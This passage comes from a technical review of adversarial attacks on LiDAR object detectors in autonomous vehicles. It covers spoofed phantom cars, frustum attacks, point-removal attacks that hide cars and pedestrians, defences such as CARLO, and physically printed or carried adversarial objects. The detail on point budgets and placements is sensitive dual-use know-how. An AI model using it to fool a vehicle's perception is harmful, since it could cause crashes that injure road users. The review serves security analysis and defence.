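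Optimising the points with access to Apollo's network worked much better. The search shifted and stretched the whole group of points until the network detected it as an obstacle. With 60 points, it succeeded on about 75 per cent of scans, a higher rate than 160 randomly arranged points achieved. The average success rate across attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points was 43.3 per cent.

All 300 test scans came from a single 30-second drive, so many of them must have been nearly identical, and the 75 per cent success rate may not hold on other roads. After a 60-point attack had succeeded on one scan, the same points kept producing a phantom more than 75 per cent of the time, on average, over the next 15 scans, or about a second and a half.

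An attacker can also add far fewer points than the detector uses. In one successful attack, Cao and colleagues added 20 points and Apollo detected an obstacle made of 283. The other 263 were genuine reflections from the road. Apollo flattens the scene into a 512 by 512 grid seen from above and keeps a few summary values for each cell, such as the number of points, their average height and their maximum height. This loses much of the height information, so the road surface can become part of the phantom obstacle. Cao and colleagues propose filtering out the road before this step, which would presumably raise the number of points an attack needs.

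In Apollo's simulator, a phantom obstacle made the car plan a stop from 43 km/h within one second. That would require a deceleration of about 1.2 g, slightly more than ordinary tyres can deliver, but the simulator doesn't model the physics of braking. The test still shows that the phantom got past the later stages of the software and changed a driving decision.

### Why do 60 points pass for 2,000?

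The optimised points were specific to one network. Sun and colleagues took 20 attacks that fooled a newer version of Apollo and tried them on PointPillars and on PointRCNN, which works on points directly, but none succeeded. They then looked for a weakness that all three detectors share.

Real cars sometimes return very few points because another vehicle blocks the view or because they are far away, and a detector has to learn to recognise those cars too. But a car six metres ahead with nothing blocking the view must return more than 40 points, and the team suspected that detectors don't account for this. They moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones to just in front of the self-driving vehicle. All three detectors still reported a car every time, with almost unchanged confidence. One of the partly hidden cars had only 38 points.

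This gives an attacker ready-made arrangements of points to use without access to the network. Sun and colleagues inserted such fragments into about 15,000 KITTI scans and counted an attack as successful if the detector reported a vehicle at the chosen place with at least its normal minimum confidence. With more than 60 points, more than 80 per cent of attacks succeeded on each of the three detectors, and the success rate levelled off at around 85 per cent beyond 80 points. Sixty points are about 3 per cent of the points a real car at that place would return.

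Training the detectors on examples of the attack helped only a little. Adding 60-point phantoms to the training scans lowered the attack's success rate from 84 to 70 per cent on PointPillars and from 88 to 80 per cent on PointRCNN. Both detectors also became more than ten percentage points worse at finding the hardest real cars, which are the ones that resemble the phantoms.

A better defence checks whether the laser has measured surfaces behind a supposed car, through the space the car should occupy. If it has, the car probably isn't there. Sun and colleagues built this check into a tool called CARLO and report that it cut the attacks' average success rate to 5.5 per cent. With a redesigned detector that also uses the scene from the sensor's viewpoint, the rate was 2.3 per cent.

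*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the check works much less well at a distance. Fewer beams pass through a box 30 metres away, so there is less evidence that it is empty, and phantoms at that distance succeeded about as often with CARLO as without it. CARLO also gave attackers a new way to hide real cars, because points spoofed behind a car made CARLO reject the car as a phantom. With up to 200 points, this worked on as many as 40 per cent of cars 50 metres away.

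### What does a camera add?

Most driving systems combine LiDAR with cameras, and the camera image of an empty road often exposes a phantom. Hallyburton and colleagues placed phantoms of up to 200 points in front of the car and tested four detectors that use both sensors. Three, Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD, generally registered fewer than 5 per cent of the phantoms as objects. The fourth, EPNET, was vulnerable, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even on unaltered scans.

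The low figures for Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet are partly due to their design. Both detectors first find a car in the camera image and then search only the LiDAR points in that direction, so they can't detect a phantom car where the image shows none.

However, an image doesn't directly measure how far away a car is. If an attacker adds points in front of or behind a real car, in the same line of sight, the camera image shows a car in the direction of the LiDAR detection, and the two sensors appear to agree. Hallyburton and colleagues named this the frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region that projects from the camera through the outline of the car. In their example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 points. Adding 20 points scattered around a position seven metres behind it was enough to make Frustum PointNet report the car there instead.

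The team simulated more than 75 million of these attacks, using 2 to 200 points each, on seven detectors. For each real car, they recorded whether any attack produced a phantom and, if so, the smallest number of points that produced one.

- For cars 15 to 40 metres away, nearly 100 per cent were open to attack on every detector, including those with cameras.
- The smallest successful number averaged below 20 on nearly all the detectors.
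- Two points were sometimes enough, if they were at the best distance.
- With 60 points, the share of vulnerable cars was already close to its maximum.

These figures describe the attacker's best case. A car counted as vulnerable if any attack worked in a grid of point counts and distances, from ten metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. If each placement succeeded only 5 per cent of the time, and the grid had 40 independent placements, at least one would work on 87 per cent of cars. The average smallest number of points also leaves out every car on which no attack worked. An attacker who gets one try and can't check the result should expect to need more than 20 points, but the published averages don't show how many more.

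The exact pattern mattered little in the frustum attack, where a random cluster worked about as well as points copied from a real car. The random shapes tried by Cao and colleagues failed, but they spread over two metres of depth on an open road and had to fool Apollo. The frustum attack used a compact cluster in line with a real car and was tested on different detectors.

### Larger budgets and newer detectors

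The number of points spoofers can inject has grown quickly. Cao and colleagues credit Shin's team with injecting ten in 2017. They injected about 100 themselves, 60 of them reliably, and Sun and colleagues raised the reliable number to 200 a year later. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) cites 4,200 for the PLA-LiDAR attack of 2023 and 16,000 for PhantomLidar in 2025, though attackers who can inject many points can't necessarily place each one exactly where they need it. PLA-LiDAR caused false detections in PointPillars and SECOND 51 to 98 per cent of the time.

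ATLAS is a set of simulated attacks on street scans from the Waymo Open Dataset. Zhang and colleagues copied the points of real vehicles into other scenes and removed any points that a nearer object would have blocked. In half of the tests, the copied vehicle stayed at a constant distance of between 15 and 20 metres ahead of the moving car. In the other half, it stayed at a fixed place on the road, which was 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car at the end of the attack and possibly farther away before that.

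The table shows the share of fixed phantoms that each detector reported, by number of injected points. The last column shows how often the detector missed a real vehicle after an attack designed to remove 90 per cent of the vehicle's points. Clean accuracy is mean average precision (mAP), the standard detector score. It runs from 0 to 100, and missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes lower it.

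| Detector | Scans used | Clean mAP | Phantom, 100–200 points | Phantom, 300–500 points | Phantom, 500–1,000 points | Real vehicle missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 16% | 30% | 32% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 14% | 26% | 33% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 18% | 31% | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 18% | 33% | 37% | 71% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 20% | 36% | 37% | 68% |
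| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 18% | 36% | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 19% | 41% | 46% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 23% | 49% | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 21% | 44% | 50% | 50% |

The lower success rates in ATLAS are poor evidence that newer detectors are harder to fool. Its attacks used up to 1,000 points and succeeded on about half of the attempts at most, while Sun and colleagues reached 85 per cent with 80 points. But ATLAS has a much stricter test of success. The detector's box must overlap the phantom's true box by at least 70 per cent, measured as the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. If a phantom car is 4.5 metres long and the detector's box is the right size but 0.8 metres too far forward, the attack fails, although a real vehicle would probably still brake. The phantoms in ATLAS were also farther away, and the two studies have no detector in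 common.

The strict test has the opposite effect on hiding attacks, because it counts a car as missed even when the detector reports it with a box 0.8 metres out of place. The last column therefore probably overstates how many vehicles disappeared completely.

Extra points didn't always help the attack. When the phantom kept its distance from the moving car, CenterPoint reported 11 per cent of phantoms with 100–200 points and 10 per cent of those with 500–1,000. It reported three times as many of the phantoms with 500–1,000 points when they stayed at a fixed place on the road. CenterPoint processes one scan at a time and can't use motion, so the difference must come from how the phantoms looked in each scan. Distance is a plausible cause, because a few hundred points are closer to what a real car returns from 30 metres than from 15.

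LoGoNet's camera gave no clear protection. Although the attack altered only the LiDAR data, LoGoNet reported fixed phantoms at least as often as any of the LiDAR-only detectors that use one scan. This differs greatly from the 5 per cent that Hallyburton and colleagues measured on most of their camera-equipped detectors. LoGoNet mixes features from both sensors and doesn't require a car in the image first, so strong LiDAR evidence may outweigh an image of an empty road. A camera seems to help most when the system requires both sensors to detect the object. One detector is too few to settle this, though, and AVOD resisted isolated phantoms well even though it also mixes features.

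### Do several scans help?

In ATLAS, with 500 to 1,000 points, all four detectors that use several scans reported fixed phantoms more often than any of the five that use one, even though a system that compares successive scans could reject a car that appears from nowhere. CenterPoint offers the clearest comparison because the same design exists in single-scan and multi-scan versions. Going from one scan to four raised its phantom rate from 32 to 45 per cent but lowered its rate of missed vehicles from 77 to 59 per cent.

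Zhang and colleagues describe this mainly as a side effect of accuracy, since the detectors that scored higher on clean data were worse at rejecting phantoms and better at finding hidden vehicles. In 2020, Sun and colleagues similarly found that PointPillars and PointRCNN became easier to fool as training progressed. In the ATLAS results, however, the number of scans explains more than accuracy does. DSVT is more accurate than CenterPoint-4f (74.0 against 69.1) but detected fewer of the largest phantoms (37 per cent against 45).

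Zhang and colleagues favor an explanation based on how detectors are trained. Developers often copy cars from one training scan and paste them into another to give the detector more examples. The pasted cars can be inconsistent with what a LiDAR could see from its position, as spoofed cars are, and a detector trained on them may learn to accept both.

The main evidence for this is indirect. The team gave PHiM a memory that compares each new scan with a prediction before detection begins. If phantoms succeeded because errors build up late in the process, the memory should have lowered the phantom rate. Instead, the rate rose by about two percentage points on average, though it fell slightly in one of the six settings. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would be a more direct test.

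Older scans offer some protection at the start of an attack. When only the newest of CenterPoint-4f's four scans had points missing, the detector missed the vehicle about 47 per cent of the time. When all four were affected, it missed it about 90 per cent of the time. When the newest scan was clean and the three older ones were not, the figure dropped to about 15 per cent. Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that these detectors rely mostly on the current scan, but the clean older scans also kept nearly half of the vehicles from being missed at the start of the attack. At ten scans a second, an attacker can remove that protection by continuing for only 0.4 seconds.

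Driving systems also have a tracker, which links detections over time and estimates each object's speed. A phantom that appears once may never become a track. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore repeated the frustum attack over successive scans, moving the points slightly each time so that the phantom appeared to drive. They report that this misled the tracker and led to dangerous decisions in a simulation of the complete Apollo system. Tracking makes a brief attack less useful but can make a sustained one more harmful, because the system may register the phantom as a car approaching at speed.

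### Hiding a real car

A detector that misses a real car may let the vehicle drive into it. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) looks for the most efficient way to cause such a miss. It uses integrated gradients, which Tan and Kotthaus had used to choose a single point, and adds up each point's contribution to the detection over thousands of scans to map which parts of a car generally matter most. An attacker can prepare this map in advance and reuse it on any car.

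On KITTI, the map-guided attack hid 91 per cent of cars from the detector by altering 1,200 points. An older attack that didn't use the map hid at most 54 per cent with the same number of points, and the map-guided attack matched that with 600. The cars were five to eight metres away, where a car returns around 2,000 points, so 1,200 is more than half of a typical car's points.

You and colleagues also tested attacks that change every point within chosen slices of the scan, each one degree wide:

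| Target | Slices changed | Hidden with the map | Hidden by two older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars 5–8 m away, nuScenes | 20 | 96.6% | 78.3% and 73.5% |
| Pedestrians up to 20 m away, KITTI | 3 | 97.0% | 74.3% and 73.6% |
| Cars about 25 m away, KITTI | 5 | 94.5% | not reported |

They conclude that detectors concentrate their evidence in a small part of the object. The budgets seem less small when compared with the size of the targets. The back of a car 25 metres away is about four degrees wide, so five slices can cover all of it. A pedestrian 60 centimetres wide fills about three and a half degrees at ten metres. For nearby cars, the team divided a region one and a half times the size of the car into about 50 slices, of which the car would fill roughly 33. Hiding every car took 30 well-chosen slices. The map clearly makes the attack more efficient, but much of the gain may come from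 avoiding the empty margin around the car.

The ATLAS results also show that a detector can find a car from a small fraction of its points. When the simulated attack removed all the points in a sector 20 degrees wide, every detector missed at least 94 per cent of the targets. When a tenth of the points remained, PTT still found half of the vehicles. Removing the last few dozen points on a car can therefore affect detection more than removing the hundreds before them.

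Adding points can also hide a car. In the frustum attacks by Hallyburton and colleagues, adding up to 200 points in line with a car 35 metres away could hide about half of such cars from every detector except EPNET. This is again a best case over all the distances tried. The attack needed far fewer points than the removal attacks on nearby cars, partly because a car at 35 metres returns only about 90 points.

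Checks designed for phantoms don't help here, since the detector reports no box to check. One alternative is to look for the empty "shadow" that a solid object leaves behind it in a scan. When You and colleagues rebuilt a published method of this kind and ran it on unaltered KITTI scans, it raised a false alarm in 61 per cent of them because ordinary gaps in the data looked too much like shadows.

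### Twenty points beside each car

The nearest equivalent to the benchmark attacks adds a handful of points close to a real object. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, included one in a tool for testing detectors. Their version places 20 points within half a metre of each target's box and improves their positions by trial and selection, using only the detector's outputs and at most 1,000 queries per target. On KITTI, it lowered SECOND's mAP from 70.4 to 52.5, a loss of about a quarter. The tool's other attacks use gradients, and the table shows how much of its original mAP each detector kept:

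| Change to the KITTI scans | SECOND | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points added near each target, no gradients | 75% | not reported |
| 300 points added, shifted by up to 0.5 m | 65% | 76% |
| 1.5% of points removed | 68% | 57% |
| All points shifted by up to 5 cm | 91% | 33% |
| All points shifted by up to 10 cm | 65% | 11% |

The budgets are hard to compare because the 20 points are for each target, while the 300 seem to be for the whole scan. The totals would be equal in a street with 15 cars. The attack that removes 1.5 per cent of a scan would delete 1,500 points from a scan of 100,000. It picks the points that affect the detector's output most, which could include most of the points on several cars.

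PointPillars was much more sensitive than SECOND to small shifts of every point, but it lost less accuracy than SECOND when the attack added 300 points. As with PointNet and DGCNN, which network is more robust can depend on whether the attack changes a few points or all of them.

The mAP falls when a detector misses a car, but also when it puts a box in the wrong place or reports an object that doesn't exist, so a loss of a quarter of the mAP doesn't mean that the attack hid a quarter of the cars. The mAP can also barely change when an attack works. In ATLAS, MSF-8f reported 54 per cent of the largest fixed phantoms, yet its mAP fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, because each phantom was one false object among many real ones. Gkillas and colleagues' 20-point result shows that a few points near each car can make a detector considerably less accurate, but they give no count of vanished cars or phantoms,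 so we can't tell how often a car would disappear.

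## Can the chosen points be produced in the real world?

Nearly all the attacks described so far change coordinates in a stored file. To change what a car's LiDAR measures, an attacker has to alter the light that reaches the sensor, either with a laser or by putting something in the scene. Zhao and colleagues suggested using lasers, reflectors or moved objects for nudge attacks, and they call moving one point "a feasible simple attack in practice", but they tested none of these methods.

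Their estimate of one laser or mirror per inserted point is too high when the points are close together, because one pulsed laser can produce several returns in succession, and spoofers had already injected about 100 points by 2019. The estimate is more accurate for points in widely separated directions. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, puts the horizontal reach of current injection attacks at about 10 degrees. That covers 3.5 metres at a distance of 20 metres, which is wider than a car, but only 1.2 metres at a distance of seven metres.

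### Points have to lie on the sensor's beams

In a benchmark cloud, an attacker can choose all three coordinates of a point. A LiDAR's hardware sets the beam angles, so the attacker can slide a point along its beam but can't move it sideways. Rotating LiDARs commonly have 16, 32 or 64 fixed vertical angles. Guesmi and Shafique add that many record only the strongest return from each beam, so a small object in front of a car usually replaces a point on the car instead of adding one to the cloud. In this respect, placing the object resembles a nudge attack.

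Many positions that a digital attack might choose cannot be produced in the real world. ModelNet40 clouds cover every side of an object, but a LiDAR records only the side facing it. A solid object placed in front of a car can only bring a return closer to the sensor. Even in front of the car, most positions fall between beams. With beams 0.2 by 0.4 degrees apart, as before, the gaps at 20 metres are 7 and 14 centimetres. A chosen position can therefore be almost 8 centimetres from the nearest beam at 20 metres, and almost 20 centimetres at 50 metres.

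A forged return also has to arrive at the right time, since an error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres. Scaled up to a car 4.5 metres long, the largest displacement in Kim's attack would be about 9 centimetres, which is less than that error. The One Point Attack would place its point about 2.2 metres from the car, so an error of 15 centimetres would matter much less.

Precise timing is harder against newer sensors, which often randomise when they send their pulses. Of the nine LiDARs Guesmi and Shafique compare, five of the six newer models do this, and none of the three first-generation models does.

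Using an object avoids the timing problem but creates others. Anything suspended two metres from a car needs a support, which produces its own returns. The number of returns also changes with distance. An object 7 centimetres wide and 14 high catches about one beam at 20 metres, but about eight when the LiDAR is within seven metres.

Finally, the sensor and the target move. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between sweeps of a LiDAR that completes ten a second. If the car crosses the sensor's view 20 metres away, it shifts by four degrees, or 20 horizontal beam positions, between sweeps. *LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) lists sensitivity to the target's movement as a main weakness of laser attacks.

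### Every scan samples the surface again

An attacker can set the exact position of a point in a file, but the points recorded from a physical surface depend on where a scanner's beams land. Suppose an attacker reproduces one displaced point as a thin spike on a printed object, and a program then samples 1,024 points at random, evenly over the whole surface. If the spike makes up 1/1,024 of the area, it receives one point on average, but 37 per cent of the time it receives none. A point near the tip is even less likely. If the spike is a cone, its outer half has only a quarter of its area, so the sample will include a point there just 22 per cent of the time.

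Miao, Dong and colleagues, in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022), measured how well attacks survive this kind of resampling. They took the altered shapes as surfaces made of triangles, known as meshes, and sampled 1,024 new points from each. Two of the attacks, KNN and GeoA3, first alter a point cloud and then rebuild a surface from it. The other two alter the mesh directly. These are the success rates for targeted attacks on ModelNet40:

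| Attack | What it alters | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | points | 14.8% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| GeoA3 | points | 19.7% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Mesh Attack | surface | 88.1% | 94.8% | 66.8% |
| Isometric attack | surface | 98.5% | 99.6% | 84.2% |

Miao and colleagues attribute the low rates of the first two attacks to errors in rebuilding the surface. Guesmi and Shafique give a similar explanation for the KNN attack and add that it ignores how a real sensor scans. The size of the loss is uncertain because another table in Miao's paper lists rates of 32 and 41 per cent for the two point-based attacks on PointNet, without explaining why the tables differ. Both rates are still far below those for the attacks that alter the surface.

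KNN and GeoA3 are dense attacks that try to keep the surface smooth enough to print. An attack that moves only one or ten points would probably lose more of its effect when printed, because it changes so little of the surface.

### Preprocessing can discard the chosen points

A driving system also processes the scan before the network receives it. Suppose the scan of an object contains 2,048 points and the software randomly keeps 1,024. A single altered point survives half the time, and of ten altered points, five survive on average. As with the random-deletion defence, at least one of several altered points usually survives, but all of them seldom do:

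| Altered points | Average number that survive | All survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | about 12% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1% |

How much this weakens an attack depends on whether each point can fool the classifier on its own. The One Point Attack's success rate would fall from 98.7 per cent to about 49 per cent, or higher if the network misclassifies some objects without the altered point. An attack with ten points, any one of which is enough, would succeed almost as often as before. SCP relies on the combined effect of small displacements, so losing half of its points could weaken it more.

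An attacker who needs the error to last has worse odds. If the software makes a new random selection of points on every sweep, a single altered point is selected ten times in a row only 0.1 per cent of the time.

Other kinds of preprocessing can help the attacker. Farthest point sampling tends to keep stray points. In detectors that summarise the scene cell by cell, the effect of moving a point depends on which values they keep. In a cell with 20 points, raising one point by a metre raises the average height by 5 centimetres, but it can raise the maximum height by a metre. Many systems crop the scan to a region around the road, which removes any chosen point outside it.

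### SCP's printed patch

Tang and colleagues tested their sparse attack on physical objects in December 2025. They first printed ordinary objects, scanned them and confirmed that PointNet classified them correctly. They then made SCP choose points close together, so that they could print the altered region as a single patch. They attached the patch to the original object, scanned it again and resampled the point cloud. They report that the patched objects consistently fooled PointNet, but they give no success rate or number of objects. The test used a classifier on separate objects and did not involve a road, vehicle or detector.

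There was also no control patch. A plain patch of the same size might change PointNet's prediction too, since it would also cover part of the object and add an unfamiliar shape. Attaching plain patches in the same place would show how much of the effect comes from SCP's design.

The patch moves many points, and the number varies from sample to sample. In the digital version, SCP moves 34 of PointNet's 1,024 input points on average and leaves the rest unchanged. A patch also moves the surface between the chosen points. If it covers 3.3 per cent of the object's surface, an even sample of 1,024 points will place about 34 on it, but the number will usually vary between 23 and 45, and the points will be in different places each time. The attack therefore works only if the shape fools the network under many different samples.

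Requiring the points to be close together also rules out many of the combinations SCP could otherwise use. The digital attack can combine points from opposite ends of an object, so its 100 per cent success rate is a poor guide to how often a single patch would work.

### Attacks built as whole objects

Three teams have reported physical success rates for attacks designed as objects. Miao and colleagues reshaped whole objects before printing them, and Chen and colleagues printed a small object to place beside the target. In *ObjVanish*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had pedestrians carry everyday things such as boxes and umbrellas.

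| Study | Sensor and setting | Networks | Physical success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 3D scanner, printed objects | PointNet | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues | LiDAR, indoors | three detectors | 75–90% |
| Chen and colleagues | LiDAR, outdoors, cyclist 6.3–7.3 m away | detectors | over 85% |
| Li and colleagues | LiDAR on a stationary car, pedestrian walking towards it | six detectors | 82–91% |

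Miao's attack can bend any part of the object, but penalises changes in its Gaussian curvature, which measures how the surface curves at each point. At a corner of the mesh, where several triangles meet, the curvature is

$$K=\frac{2\pi-\sum_i\theta_i}{A}$$

The θ values are the triangles' angles at that corner, and A is the area around it. On a flat surface the angles add up to 2π (360 degrees), so K is zero. At the tip of a sharp spike they might add up to only 120 degrees, which makes K large. The penalty therefore discourages the isolated spikes that a one-point attack would produce.

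The team says that matching curvature guarantees that the attack is "isometric", meaning that lengths along the surface hardly change. Matching curvature alone cannot guarantee this, because doubling a flat sheet's width and height doubles every length but leaves the curvature at zero. The attack also penalises irregular edge lengths, which may help prevent such stretching.

To prepare for real scanning, Miao's team searched for the rotations and other changes that hurt the attack most, and optimised the shape to withstand them. In simulation, the targeted attack then succeeded against PointNet 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent when the team optimised for random changes instead. The team printed and scanned 50 objects from each version and measured success rates of 80.12 and 72.36 per cent. Neither figure corresponds to a whole number of objects out of 50, and the paper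 doesn't explain how the team calculated them. The gap is about four objects, which could be due to chance.

The loss between simulation and printing is more informative. It was less than four percentage points for both versions, so an attack on the whole shape can survive printing and rescanning. The classifier labeled one printed bed a stool and one printed chair a cup, as intended. However, the team used a 3D scanner, which captures an object far more completely than a LiDAR does from across a street.

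### A small object beside the target

LiDAttack, by Chen and colleagues, starts with a few points within 0.2 metres of the target. It builds a surface from them, simulates a LiDAR scan of that surface and uses the detector's output to improve the points by trial and selection. The search therefore favours shapes that still work after scanning. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector reports the wrong class or its confidence in the right one falls below the normal minimum. In digital tests on clearly visible cars, attacks with ten points succeeded 83 per cent of the time against PointRCNN, 82 per cent against PointPillars and 55 per cent against a newer detector, PV-RCNN++. With 40 points, the rates were 98, 99 and 80 per cent.

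For the physical tests, they printed objects up to 0.2 metres in each dimension. Unlike Tang's team, they compared them with ordinary objects. These are the indoor misclassification rates:

| Object beside the target | PointRCNN | PointPillars | PV-RCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerpot | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Box | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Printed adversarial object | 90% | 90% | 75% |

This is good evidence that the shape matters, because just placing something beside the target had little effect. All nine rates are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests about 20 trials each. That is enough to distinguish a rate of 90 per cent from one of 15 per cent, but not from one of 75 per cent.

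The digital point counts don't apply to the printed object. With the beam spacing used earlier, a face 0.2 metres square would return about 37 points at 6.7 metres, the distance of the outdoor test. The team describes its objects as smaller than 0.1 per cent of the target's volume. A cube of the maximum size takes up about 0.07 per cent of the box around a car, but about 0.4 per cent of the box around a cyclist, the outdoor target.

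Outdoors, the attack's success rate stayed above 85 per cent as the distance varied between 6.3 and 7.3 metres, and above 80 per cent when the angle changed by up to six degrees. The rate fell as the LiDAR came closer, because the target returned more points. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that one-metre range in 0.07 seconds, less time than one sweep takes on a LiDAR that makes ten a second. The attack may still work some of the time outside that range, but these results don't show that it could mislead an approaching car for long.

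### Pedestrians carrying everyday objects

Li's team searches through descriptions of a person carrying something, such as an umbrella held above the head. A text-to-3D model turns each description into a shape, which the method inserts into a simulated scan. The method then adjusts the description to lower the detector's confidence. Because the search is restricted to 13 kinds of everyday object, real people can reproduce the result without printing anything.

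The team tested ten adversarial poses with five people on a test field for self-driving cars. An attack succeeded if the detector found no pedestrian or if its box overlapped the real position by less than 10 per cent. This criterion is stricter than the one in ATLAS, where a slightly misplaced box could count as a missed vehicle. The detectors had received extra training on scans from the physical setting, so an unfamiliar sensor is unlikely to explain the results.

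The success rates hardly changed with the weather or walking speed, but they dropped to 72–83 per cent when the pedestrian walked across the sensor's view instead of towards it. Walking across the view is the more relevant case for someone crossing a road. Li and colleagues also report 91–96 per cent for a 32-beam LiDAR, but the only sensor they describe has 128 beams, and they don't explain where the 32-beam data came from.

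Much of the effect may come from simply carrying objects. In the simulator, the detectors found 76 to 96 per cent of unaltered pedestrians, but only 10 to 38 per cent of those in the team's initial tests with carried objects. Randomly chosen descriptions succeeded 71 per cent of the time on average across the six detectors, compared with 88 per cent for optimised ones. The team reports no similar comparison from the test field, so it is unclear how much the optimisation helped there. The field test also used no camera, which might have detected the pedestrians.

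These attacks change far more than a few points. With the same beam spacing, a pedestrian ten metres away returns about 350 points, and a box half a metre square held in front of the body would replace about 100 of them. The choice of individual points matters less than which part of the body the object covers. When Li and colleagues placed plain blocks over parts of simulated pedestrians, the attack succeeded on average 80 per cent of the time for the torso, 78 per cent for the feet, and 52 per cent for the head.
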